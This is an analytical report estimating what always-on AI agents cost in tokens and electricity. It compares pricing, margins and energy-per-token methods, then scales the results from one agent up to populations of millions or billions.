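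Storage is one of the few charges that continue while an agent is idle. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for searchable files, with the first gigabyte free. Storing 10 gigabytes of files for an agent would cost about $330 a year, even if the agent never called a model.

### Price is not cost of service

A price list shows what a customer pays, which may be well above or below what the provider spends on serving that customer. The two are linked by the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service:

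cost of service = price × (1 − gross margin)

If the margin on Fable 5.2 were 40%, Anthropic would spend $4.27 to serve a shift that it sells for $7.12. At a margin of 70%, it would spend $2.14. Both margins are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them. We couldn't infer the actual margin from a company-wide one, which averages over models and over customers who pay in different ways. A company-wide margin could be low even if selling tokens at list price were very profitable.

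If a provider makes money on batch requests at half price, its margin at full price must be at least 50%, assuming both cost the same to serve. Batch requests probably cost less, since they can run on chips that would otherwise be idle, so the true margin could be lower.

Providers also seem to set prices by looking at one another's. GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all cost $2 for input and $10 for output, while Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both start at $0.10 and $0.50. Different companies with different models seem unlikely to have identical costs.

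Some price cuts do reflect lower costs. Franzen reports that OpenAI credited improvements to inference and caching when it cut the prices of Sol and Luna to half or less of their predecessors'. Prices can also vary with the time of day. In *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), the Chinese business outlet Huxiu puts the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens at $12 on Kimi K3.1 Pro and $0.75 on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at quiet times. It reports that DeepSeek charges twice as much at busy times. The higher price partly reflects how scarce chips are at those hours. An agent that can wait for a quiet hour might do the same work for half the price.

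A list price is weak evidence of energy or chip use, because a provider can halve its price without changing how much electricity each token takes.

### Why flat subscriptions hide the cost

Many people pay a fixed monthly fee for AI and never see a price per token. At list prices, the $20 monthly fee for Anthropic's plan would cover fewer than three of the example agent's shifts on Fable, and an agent that never idled would use about $650 worth of tokens a month. Kimi sells monthly memberships at $19, $39, $99 and $199, while an agent that never idled would use about $277 worth of Kimi K3.1 Pro tokens a month.

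Flat fees can work when most subscribers use little, because light users' fees help cover the cost of heavy users. At JetBrains, for example, the heaviest third of engineers accounted for 79% of use. An always-on agent keeps working while its owner sleeps. If many subscribers ran one, the provider would have few light users left to offset the heavy ones, and would have to raise the fee, limit use or charge by the token.

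A flat fee also gives the owner little reason to fix waste. On a metered account, the standby agent that rereads its full history every half hour would add more than $1,100 to the monthly bill, and the owner would presumably notice. On a subscription, the same mistake only uses up the allowance sooner. Huxiu reports that some users of Kimi's 3D modelling tool reached their limit after a single task.

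Plans now often combine a fixed fee with metering. According to Anthropic's plan comparison, Pro customers can use Fable only by buying usage credits on top of their subscription. The more expensive Max and Ultra plans include $100 and $200 a month in usage credits, enough for 14 and 28 of the example agent's shifts on Fable. Anthropic bills companies on usage-based Enterprise plans for Fable at the standard token rates. These arrangements make the cost of an always-on agent more visible to whoever pays the bill.

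### A fixed score is not a fixed bill

The price of a given level of capability has fallen much faster than list prices suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell far faster than that average, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

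If the 13-fold annual price decline held for agents, work that costs $7.12 on Fable today would cost about $0.55 in a year, but only for an owner satisfied with today's capability. Owners who always use the newest flagship have seen much smaller cuts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the price fell 20%, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2.

The number of tokens used for the same work can also vary between models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens while completing the firm's standard set of tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. Its prices per token match the median, so it costs more to use only because it writes more.

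Settings that make a model reason for longer have a similar effect. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, the drawing cost 12 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 cents with the older GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, the newer model's drawing cost more, 89 cents compared with 63, even though every token cost less. These are single drawings, and another prompt could give a different result.

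Token use can also fall. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. With the example agent's mix, lower prices alone would reduce the cost only to 56% of the predecessor's. The rest of the saving would have to come from using roughly 40% fewer tokens. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reports that both models produce better results with fewer output tokens.

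Unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed number of questions, a persistent agent can always find more to do. When the price per token falls, an owner may let the agent run longer, have it check more often or add a second agent. If the price fell 13-fold and use rose tenfold, the bill would fall by only 23%. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. It estimated that the capacity to serve them was growing only 3.4-fold a year, and expected the shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

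## Converting tokens into electricity

Providers charge for every token an agent uses, but none has published measurements of the electricity its agents use. Outside researchers estimate it by metering open models on their own servers, dividing a server's power by the tokens it produces per second, or multiplying logged token counts by an assumed energy per token. For an agent's usual mix of tokens, the estimates range from about 3 to 250 watt-hours (Wh) per million. At a middle value of 55 Wh, the example agent would draw an average of 69 watts if it never idled.

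### Metering an agent on its own server

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, measured the energy that agents used to answer questions requiring several Wikipedia look-ups. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and the measurements covered only the graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. Reflexion, an agent that reviews its earlier attempts and tries again, used 348 Wh per question with the 70-billion-weight version. That is 136.5 times the 2.55 Wh used for an ordinary single-turn chat answer.

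The extra energy didn't always improve the answers. LATS, another agent, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, used 158 Wh per question, less than half as much as Reflexion, and got 82% right against Reflexion's 67%. Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* that a web-browsing agent's design strongly affects its energy use, and that using more energy doesn't necessarily improve results.

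If 71.4 million people each asked Reflexion one question a day, the GPUs would draw about 1 gigawatt on average, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kim and colleagues based that number of people on a low estimate of ChatGPT's daily users. They consider the result conservative because it includes only the GPUs and assumes a much smaller model than the largest in use.

But Reflexion ran alone on eight GPUs for about twelve minutes per question. With the 8-billion-weight version of the model, which ran on one GPU, Reflexion took eleven minutes and used 41.5 Wh, about an eighth as much. The measurements therefore mostly reflect how many GPUs an agent occupied and for how long. In another test with a simpler agent, serving many requests at once raised throughput 6- to 25-fold, partly because the GPU could work on other requests while one agent waited for a tool. A busy provider would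 probably need much less than a gigawatt to answer the same questions.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server with two GPUs from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. The server ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. An agent worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, one at a time. A task used about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), which is about 35 minutes of work at the server's average power of 1,406 watts.

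The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, about 63 times the 0.92 joules the same server used when it answered 16 chat requests a second. Most of this gap seems to come from batching. When the server solved maths problems one at a time, without tools, it used about 30 joules per token, 32 times the chat figure. The agent's growing context and its waits for tools roughly doubled the energy per token.

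The example agent writes 40,000 tokens in an eight-hour shift. On this server, that would take about 650 Wh at the lone agent's rate and 10 Wh at the busy rate. The 10 Wh figure is too low for a real agent because the chat prompts in the test were much shorter than an agent's context. Dedicating such a server to one agent around the clock would use about 34 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day.

### Calculating energy from throughput

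Large providers keep their servers busy with many users at once. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modelled that situation at Microsoft. In simplified form, their equation is:

energy per answer = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

If a server draws 7 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second across all its users, a 300-token answer takes about 0.3 Wh at a PUE of 1.2.

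Oviedo and colleagues took throughput from benchmarks of open models on fully loaded servers with eight or ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. They then ran 10,000 simulations, varying the answer length, power level and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion weights, a typical chat answer used a median of 0.31 Wh, and half of the simulated answers used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Long answers, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, used 3.91 Wh.

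For Llama 3.1 70B, the same method gives 0.09 Wh per chat answer. Kim and colleagues measured 2.55 Wh for that model, 28 times as much, even though they counted only the GPUs' energy. They used older chips and served one request at a time. Oviedo and colleagues argue that estimates based on such setups overstate production energy by a factor of 4 to 20.

If Reflexion still used 136.5 times as much energy as a chat answer on a busy server, a question would take about 12 Wh, and the 1 gigawatt estimate would fall to about 37 megawatts. The 37 megawatt figure is probably too low, because each call in the agent's loop includes more text than a chat prompt. The 1 gigawatt estimate seems too high, and at least as far off.

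The throughput method is much weaker for agents with long contexts. Oviedo and colleagues suggest adding up an agent's output tokens over all its steps, which gives 31 to 41 Wh per shift for the example agent. But their main analysis assumes 500 input tokens per answer, and they leave out the overhead of tool calls and long contexts. The example agent reads about 250 tokens for every token it writes, so 31 to 41 Wh is better read as a minimum.

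### Multiplying logs by energy per token

Couch had token logs from his coding agent and needed an energy figure for each kind of token. He started from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's older GPT-4o model used 40 Wh to read about 100,000 tokens and write about 530. To divide the 40 Wh between reading and writing, he assumed that energy follows price and that an output token therefore takes five times as much as a fresh input token. If f is the energy per million fresh tokens, then

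0.1 × f + 0.00053 × 5f = 40 Wh

and f is about 390 Wh. Output comes to 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Anthropic then charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads, so Couch put those at 39 Wh.

Applied to one shift of the example agent, these factors give:

- cache reads: 9.6 million × 39 Wh per million = 374 Wh
- fresh input: 0.36 million × 390 Wh per million = 140 Wh
- output: 0.04 million × 1,950 Wh per million = 78 Wh

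The total is about 593 Wh for 10 million tokens, or 59 Wh per million. Cache reads use 63% of that energy, though each one takes little.

In the analysis that Skeptical Science republished, Hausfather estimated that his 3.2 billion tokens took 170 kWh, or 53 Wh per million, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The two results are close but not independent. Hausfather tried three published sets of factors, including Couch's, and his central estimate also assumes that a cache read takes 10% as much energy as fresh input.

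Couch's median session used an estimated 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600 Wh, a 15-fold difference. Nearly all of the difference comes from session length, because the estimates per million tokens are similar, at 69 Wh for Couch and 60 Wh for Hausfather.

Couch calls his price-based assumption "pretty silly" and writes that he has no idea whether his cache factors are reasonable. He mentions an analysis that found output takes about 15 times as much computation as input for prompts of a few thousand tokens. Using a ratio of 15 instead of 5 would raise the example agent's figure only from 59 to 71 Wh per million tokens.

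The starting point matters more. Using Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token prompt makes the factors about half as large and gives 30 Wh per million tokens for the example agent. The longer prompt seems the better match because the agent's context averages 109,000 tokens.

On Claude Fable 5.2, a cache read costs 2.5% of the input price. Using that ratio to estimate energy would lower the example agent's figure from 59 to 31 Wh per million tokens, even if its chips did the same work.

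Josh You, who wrote the Epoch AI estimate, suggested a check against Anthropic's total power use. On a typical day, Couch used 1,300 Wh and about $17.50 worth of tokens. At that ratio, Anthropic's annual revenue, then about $10 billion, would correspond to roughly 85 megawatts for serving models. Josh You estimated that Anthropic used more than 80 megawatts for this. The match only weakly supports the factors, because the 80-megawatt figure is a lower bound and Josh You's work underlies both sides of the comparison.

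### What re-reading the context takes

The energy used by a cache read depends on how many tokens the model writes, because the chips fetch the stored results again for each one. A call that writes 400 tokens fetches the whole context about 400 times, roughly ten times as often as a call that writes 40, but the provider bills both calls for the same number of cache reads.

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived an equation that separates these costs. They fitted it to measurements of 13 open models on H100 chips, with an average error of about 12%. They then applied it to the median call in Liu and colleagues' Copilot data, which had 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. For an 8-billion-weight model, the GPU energy was:

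| Part of the call | No caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1,208 joules | 89 joules |
| Reading stored results during output | 574 joules | 574 joules |
| Other work to write the output | 6 joules | 6 joules |
| Total | 1,788 joules | 669 joules |

Caching cuts prefill energy by 93% but total energy by only 63%. Reading the stored results uses 86% of the remaining energy.

By these figures, a cached token takes about a third as much energy as a fresh one, well above the 10% that Couch and Hausfather assumed. The share should be lower for large models because, in the equation, prefill energy grows with the square of the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), while the energy for reading stored results grows only in proportion to the width. In a model four times as wide but otherwise alike, a cached token would take about 11% as much energy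 as a fresh one.

The share would rise to about 18% for the example agent, which writes about 440 tokens per call instead of the 247 used here. Both results fall within Hausfather's range of 1% to 25%. But the equation is based on models that fit on one GPU, so applying it to the largest models is speculative.

*PrefixBench-H100* (2026) measured the energy savings directly for shorter prompts. Reusing the stored results for 8,192 tokens lowered energy per request by 20% to 31%, depending on the serving software and the calculation method. The test ran one request at a time, so the server's fixed power probably accounts for part of the remaining energy use.

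Vartziotis and colleagues modelled the memory reads for each call in their engineer's log of roughly a billion tokens. Their central estimate was 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh. EcoLogits, a widely available calculator that counts only output tokens when it estimates GPU energy, gave 9.9 kWh for the same log. When Vartziotis and colleagues left the cached context out of their model, their central estimate fell to 37 kWh.

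In their model, reading earlier context during output accounts for about 90% of the computing equipment's energy use. This is also the least certain part of the model, because the researchers had checked it only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, while the calls in the log carried hundreds of times more context. In an experiment with three open models, they confirmed that the time per output token rises almost linearly with context length. That supports the form of the equation but can't confirm how many joules each read takes.

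Vartziotis and colleagues say their figures are at or near the high end of the plausible range. When they used the energy an H100 chip needs to read memory at full power, their low estimate fell from 105 to 33 kWh. That is about 33 Wh per million tokens, which is within the range of Hausfather's estimates.

### Model size and measurement boundaries

The same tokens can take ten times as much energy on one model as on another. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that running their engineer's whole log on Opus 4.8 would take 10.2 times the energy of running it on the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Hausfather estimates that frontier models use 5 to 7 times as much energy as small ones, though he inferred this from prices.

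A model's total number of weights is an unreliable guide to its energy use. Mixtral 8x22B has more weights than Llama 3.1 70B, but Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.06 Wh per chat answer for Mixtral and 0.09 Wh for Llama. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Outsiders don't know how many weights a closed model has or how many are active at a time. This uncertainty accounts for the whole range of 105 to 585 kWh in Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate.

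Estimates also differ because they count different parts of the system. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources, recorded what each one counted, and converted them to a common boundary that includes accelerators, the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead. It multiplied estimates that covered only accelerators by 1.72, and those that covered the server but no overhead by 1.13.

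The factor of 1.72 comes from Google's measurements of its Gemini chatbot. *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* (Mytton) reports Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt. Accelerators used 58% of that, processors and memory 24%, and spare capacity and the data centre itself 18%. Dividing 1 by 0.58 gives 1.72. This is slightly too large for Bahi's boundary because Google's total includes idle machines, which account for about 10% of it. Without them, the factor would be about 1.55.

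Bahi tested the conversion on a second figure from Google, 0.10 Wh for accelerators alone. Multiplying it by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well below 0.24 Wh. The 0.10 Wh figure came from unusually busy machines in Google's most efficient data centres, and a boundary factor can't correct for that.

For a short chat answer, the 33 converted estimates still range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. The five that describe the default models of ChatGPT and Gemini or a similar large deployment range only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Most of the disagreement about chatbots therefore disappears when the estimates cover similar models on similarly busy servers.

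Applying the same factors to the two metering studies, which Bahi's collection doesn't include, raises Reflexion's figure from 348 Wh to about 600 Wh and the SWE-bench task's from 830 Wh to about 940 Wh. The gap between them shrinks from 2.4-fold to 1.6-fold, although the tasks, models and chips have little in common.

Metering only the GPUs would have missed 41% to 45% of the energy that Luo and colleagues' server used. Its CPUs drew 333 watts during the agent's work, 23.7% of the total. They drew about 340 watts in the chat test too, when they ran no tools, so most of this power seems to go to keeping the server on rather than to the commands and software tests that Luo and colleagues link it to. A lone agent accounts for all of that fixed power, while on a shared server each user accounts for a small part.

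Bahi has much less data on agents. The database lists 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and 2,150 Wh for a developer's day with such agents. The first figure comes from Hausfather alone, and the second is the midpoint between his daily estimate and Couch's. Bahi describes the agent values as the least certain in the database because they rest on two people's logs and on the energy used for cache reads, which no provider discloses.

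The database also gives 321 Wh for a coding session, but this is the midpoint between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh and doesn't describe a typical session for either man. Because their energy per token is so similar, counting tokens is a safer way to estimate another agent's energy use than counting sessions.

### The example agent's average draw

The estimates for agents with long contexts differ mainly in how they treat earlier text:

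| Estimate | Wh per million tokens | Energy of earlier context |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo and colleagues, applied to the example agent | 3–4 | Left out |
| EcoLogits, on Vartziotis and colleagues' log | 10 | Left out |
| Skeptical Science | 53 (22–103) | 10% of fresh input (1–25%) |
| Couch's factors, applied to the example agent | 59 | 10% of fresh input |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | about 250 (105–585) | Memory reads for each output token |

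For a frontier model on a busy server, 55 Wh per million tokens seems reasonable, with a range of 20 to 100. It lies between the two log-based results, and the range is close to Hausfather's. The methods that give 10 Wh or less leave out most of what an agent does. The estimate of 250 Wh can't be ruled out, but according to its source it is probably high.

At 30 million tokens a day, the example agent would use 1.65 kWh daily. That is an average of 69 watts, somewhat more than Hausfather's laptop draws.

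| Pattern of use | Energy per day | Average draw |
|---|---|---|
| Never idle | 1.65 kWh (0.6–3.0) | 69 W (25–125) |
| One eight-hour shift | 0.55 kWh (0.2–1.0) | 23 W (8–42) |
| The same shift, plus half-hourly checks with full history | 1.15 kWh | 48 W |
| Mostly dormant | 0.017 kWh (0.006–0.03) | 0.7 W (0.25–1.25) |

The 55 Wh figure doesn't apply to the checks in the third row, because they have a different mix of tokens. With 58% of the input cached, 32 checks of 100,000 tokens use about 0.6 kWh in total by Couch's factors, slightly more than the agent uses for its eight hours of work.

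An agent that never idled would use about 50 kWh a month, or 6% of the 863 kWh that Vartziotis and colleagues give for an average US household. At 16.8 cents per kWh, the US household price that Bahi uses, a day's electricity would cost 28 cents. That day's tokens cost $21.36 on Fable 5.2, so electricity would be little more than 1% of the token price.

The 69 watts cover the accelerators, the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead, but not idle capacity, hardware manufacturing or any separate computer that runs the agent's tools. Only one of the 132 energy values in Bahi's database fully includes idle machines. To estimate the total energy of a large service, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31 to account for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. With that factor, the example agent's share would be about 90 watts.

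### How quickly efficiency is improving

The amount of arithmetic leading AI chips do per joule doubles about every two years, according to an Epoch AI trend cited by Skeptical Science. Skeptical Science also reports a 150-fold improvement since 2016, though doubling every two years would give only 32-fold in a decade. The larger figure probably includes the switch to less precise numbers, which take less energy to process.

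Comparisons between recent chip generations also depend on number precision. Nvidia's B300 does 3.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the 2022 H100 when each chip uses its least precise number format. At equal precision, Blackwell chips improve on the H100 by 47% to 82%, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Oviedo and colleagues cite. A provider gets the larger saving only if its model still works well with less precise numbers.

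Google makes its own accelerators, called TPUs. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* reports that the latest generation, Ironwood, is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as the first Cloud TPU from 2018. It adds that Google's total footprint is still rising because use is growing faster than efficiency.

Energy per prompt has fallen much faster than chip efficiency alone would explain. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* reports that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell by a factor of 33 over twelve months. Bahi places the drop between May 2024 and May 2025. Better chips, models and serving software all contributed.

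Part of the drop may also come from how Google defines the median. As Couch explains, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average and uses the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. If a smaller model takes over enough of the traffic, the median can fall sharply even when no model has become more efficient. The 33-fold drop for chatbot prompts is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much energy agents will use.

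Further savings seem likely. Oviedo and colleagues expect an 8- to 20-fold reduction in energy use from measures that providers have partly adopted or could adopt soon. In their optimistic case, better hardware cuts energy use by a factor of 2, better serving by 2.5 and better models by 4. These estimates are for short prompts, whereas an agent with a long context would benefit most from measures that shrink the stored results or the context itself.

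Model designers can shrink the stored results by letting several parts of the model share them. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that heavy sharing lowers the energy per output token from about 150 to 60 millijoules for an 8-billion-weight model with a short prompt. Owners can also shorten the context, for example by starting a new session for every task. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this would have reduced their engineer's energy use by up to 61%.

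If chip efficiency doubled in two years and nothing else changed, the example agent's power draw would fall from 69 to about 35 watts. Doubling the agent's token use would cancel the saving.

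## Scaling from one agent to a population

An example agent that never idles draws 69 watts on average. A billion of them would draw 69 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of 69 large nuclear reactors. That total depends heavily on how busy the agents are and how much energy they use per token. Another method of estimating energy per token gives a figure about 30 times as high.

### The population formula

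If each of N agents uses E watt-hours a day, their average draw in watts is

P = N × E ÷ 24

because a day has 24 hours. For a billion agents, as Bahi points out, every 24 watt-hours (Wh) per agent per day adds one gigawatt. A gigawatt sustained for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The example agent uses 30 million tokens a day if it never idles. At 55 Wh per million tokens, its daily energy use E is 1,650 Wh, and a billion such agents draw 69 GW. At $1 per million tokens, each agent costs $30 a day. The table applies the same inputs to four population sizes and three duty cycles. A 33% duty cycle means one eight-hour shift every day of the year.

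| Agents | Duty cycle | Average draw | Electricity per year | Token bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 0.003 GW | 0.03 TWh | $0.55 billion |
| 1 million | 33% | 0.023 GW | 0.2 TWh | $3.7 billion |
| 1 million | 100% | 0.069 GW | 0.6 TWh | $11 billion |
| 100 million | 5% | 0.34 GW | 3 TWh | $55 billion |
| 100 million | 33% | 2.3 GW | 20 TWh | $365 billion |
| 100 million | 100% | 6.9 GW | 60 TWh | $1.1 trillion |
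| 1 billion | 5% | 3.4 GW | 30 TWh | $550 billion |
| 1 billion | 33% | 23 GW | 200 TWh | $3.7 trillion |
| 1 billion | 100% | 69 GW | 600 TWh | $11 trillion |
| 10 billion | 5% | 34 GW | 300 TWh | $5.5 trillion |
| 10 billion | 33% | 230 GW | 2,000 TWh | $37 trillion |
| 10 billion | 100% | 690 GW | 6,000 TWh | $110 trillion |

Across the full range of 20 to 100 Wh per million tokens, a billion agents that never idle would draw 25 to 125 GW. Running them would cost $7.8 trillion on Claude Fable 5.2 or $2.5 trillion on GPT-6.2 Sol. In the last row, the bill is close to the world's annual economic output, while the electricity is about a fifth of current world use.

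Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents nonstop on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so one agent isn't equivalent to one worker.

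Some advertised agent populations aren't running. MatrAIx's *Simulate Before Reality* displays a "live population" of 8.3 billion agents, but further down the page it gives the same number for its collection of personas, which are profiles customers can use to simulate people. A stored profile uses almost no electricity until someone runs it.

The best evidence on how busy personal agents are comes from a four-week experiment in June 2026, in which 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent. The agents checked the community calendar, signed their owners up for events and negotiated introductions with other agents. They processed 17.5 billion tokens, according to Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026). That is 2.6 million per agent per day, or 9% of what the example agent would use if it never idled. A billion such agents would draw about 6 GW and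 cost about $950 billion a year, assuming the example agent's mix of tokens.

The table also assumes that resource use per agent stays the same as the population grows. This seems reasonable when the agents work independently. *CityReal* (2026), a simulator of city life, reports costs that rise roughly in proportion to the number of agents, apart from a one-time calibration cost of about $248. The table's totals would be far too low for agents that all read one another's messages.

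### Ten delegated tasks a day

Bahi applies the same formula to people rather than agents. Each profile below describes one person's daily use, multiplied by a billion people.

| Profile | Daily use per person | Wh per day | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional chat | 5 short answers | 1.7 | 0.07 GW |
| Daily chat | 20 short answers, 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 0.9 GW |
| Knowledge work | 30 short answers, 10 reasoning answers, 5 long documents | 72 | 3.0 GW |
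| Calculator's example day | 20 short answers, 3 reasoning answers, 1 long document, 1 agent task, 2 images | 176 | 7.3 GW |
| Images and video | 20 short answers, 20 images, 2 videos | 279 | 12 GW |
| Agent-assisted development | 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 | 63 GW |

The single agent task uses 85% of the energy in the calculator's example day, and the ten tasks use nearly all of it in the last profile. The last profile results in 63 GW, close to the projected 2026 average of 64.5 GW for all data centres combined.

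The 63 GW adds little independent support for the 69 GW in the scenario table, because both figures come largely from Hausfather. Bahi's value for an agent task is Hausfather's estimate, which assumes an average of 2.9 million tokens. Ten tasks therefore come to 29 million tokens, almost the same as the example agent's 30 million. Hausfather's energy per token is also close to the 55 Wh per million tokens used here. The ranges nearly match too, since Bahi's works out at 25 to 122 GW.

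Bahi presents the profiles as illustrations of scale, not forecasts. They leave out training and hold efficiency constant.

### Working down from human labour

Another method ignores chips and token logs and starts with the amount of human work that AI might do. One model from 2026 converts each workday into tokens, the tokens into revenue, the revenue into the cost of serving them, and part of that cost into electricity. With its central values, the calculation for one workday is:

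| Step | Central value | Result for one workday |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for eight hours of human work | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Price per million tokens | $1.40 | $16.80 of revenue |
| Share of revenue spent on serving | 60% | $10.08 |
| Electricity's share of serving cost | 12% | $1.21 |
| Price of electricity | $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

In the model, a billion worker-equivalents use about 5,000 TWh a year, equal to some 15% of the world's electricity use. This assumes the table's 20 kWh per worker-equivalent per workday and 250 workdays a year.

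Because these values are uncertain, the model draws each input at random from a range, hundreds of times, and reports the spread of results. Tokens per workday affect the result most. The first version used about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700 a day. Data on real workflows later lowered the daily cost to $16.80, which by itself cuts the electricity estimate about 40-fold.

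The method measures workdays of output, which are closer to what people want from AI than a count of agents is. It also makes the assumptions about adoption explicit. But its last four steps convert a price into an estimate of electricity use without any information about the machines.

Those four steps imply a value for energy per token:

$1.40 × 0.60 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 per kWh = 1.68 kWh

That is 1,680 Wh per million tokens, about 30 times the log-based estimate of 55 Wh. At 55 Wh, the same billion worker-equivalents would need 165 TWh a year instead of about 5,000. The two methods give similar token counts for a day of work (12 million and 10 million), so almost all of the gap comes from the energy per token.

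### Where the 30-fold gap comes from

At 1,680 Wh per million tokens, the example agent would draw 2.1 kilowatts during its shift, so a 7-kilowatt server could support about three such agents. At 55 Wh per million tokens, the same server could support about a hundred. Three seems very few for a busy provider, but outsiders can't see how many agents share a server.

High profit margins could explain part of the gap. If providers spend much less than 60% of their revenue on serving, less of the price can go to electricity. The 60% is based on reported company-wide margins of about 33% to 42% at OpenAI and Anthropic. For margins alone to close the gap, serving would have to cost only 2% of revenue, a gross margin of 98%. DeepSeek once published a theoretical cost of 15.5% of revenue, which would still leave an eightfold gap. Margins on tokens sold at list price are probably higher than company-wide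 margins and could plausibly explain a factor of two or more.

The electricity share appears inconsistent with the price of 6 cents per kWh that the model uses to convert dollars into energy. The share is based partly on a 1-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. With the construction cost spread over three to five years, electricity makes up 10% to 16% of the total. But a site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh, so $1.3 billion works out to about 15 cents per kWh. At 6 cents, the electricity would cost $526 million a year and make up only 4% to 7% of the total. Including staff, networking and other overheads would lower that share further.

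The assumed token price is also too high for today's models. The central assumption is $1, but the range extends to $9, which raises the average to $1.40. The example agent's blended price on Fable 5.2 is $0.71.

The log-based figure could instead be too low, for two possible reasons. The models might be larger than the estimates assume, though Hausfather and Couch already had large commercial models in mind, and even Vartziotis and colleagues' highest estimate, 585 Wh per million tokens, is only about a third of 1,680. Idle capacity would explain less of the gap. Oviedo and colleagues' factor of 1.31 raises 55 Wh only to 72, and reaching 1,680 would take about 30 servers switched on for every one in use.

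Together, these explanations account for most of the difference, though none is enough alone. The next table applies the corrections in sequence. The 5.5% is the middle of the corrected range for electricity, and the 30% serving cost assumes a 70% margin.

| Cumulative change | Wh per million tokens | Multiple of log-based figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour model's central values | 1,680 | 31 |
| Price of $0.71 instead of $1.40 | 850 | 15 |
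| Electricity at 5.5% of serving cost instead of 12% | 390 | 7 |
| Serving at 30% of revenue instead of 60% | 195 | 3.5 |
| Idle capacity added to the log-based figure | 195 | 2.7 |

Uncertainty about model size and cached text could easily account for the remaining factor of 2.7. The log-based figure therefore seems closer to the truth, though it may still be too low. The true value could plausibly be 100 to 200 Wh per million tokens, which would multiply every electricity figure in the scenario table by two to four.

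One provider could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing how much electricity its serving machines used in a month, including idle machines, and how many tokens it served in that month, split into fresh input, cache reads and output. Separate totals for agents would be even more useful because chat has a different mix of tokens. Google has already measured its chatbot's energy use this way. Publishing a gross margin would help much less because converting it into energy requires guessing electricity's share of the cost.

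Even a provider's total power use for serving, compared with its revenue, would help test these estimates. For $10 billion of annual revenue, the labour model's central values imply an average of about 1,400 MW, while Couch's ratio of energy to spending implies 85 MW.

### What large simulations have needed

Researchers have simulated populations of a million or more agents by making each agent do very little. The agents stand in for people in studies of how rumours spread or opinions shift.

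*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) simulated a social network with one million users. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the simulation finished within a week on 24 Nvidia A100 chips. It covered 60 steps of three simulated minutes each, or three hours. At each step, an ordinary user had a 1% chance of being active, so the average user acted less than once during the run.

If the run took the full week, it was 56 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would have taken about 1,300 chips, which would draw roughly half a megawatt at 400 watts each. A million example agents at a 5% duty cycle would draw 3.4 megawatts, including the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead.

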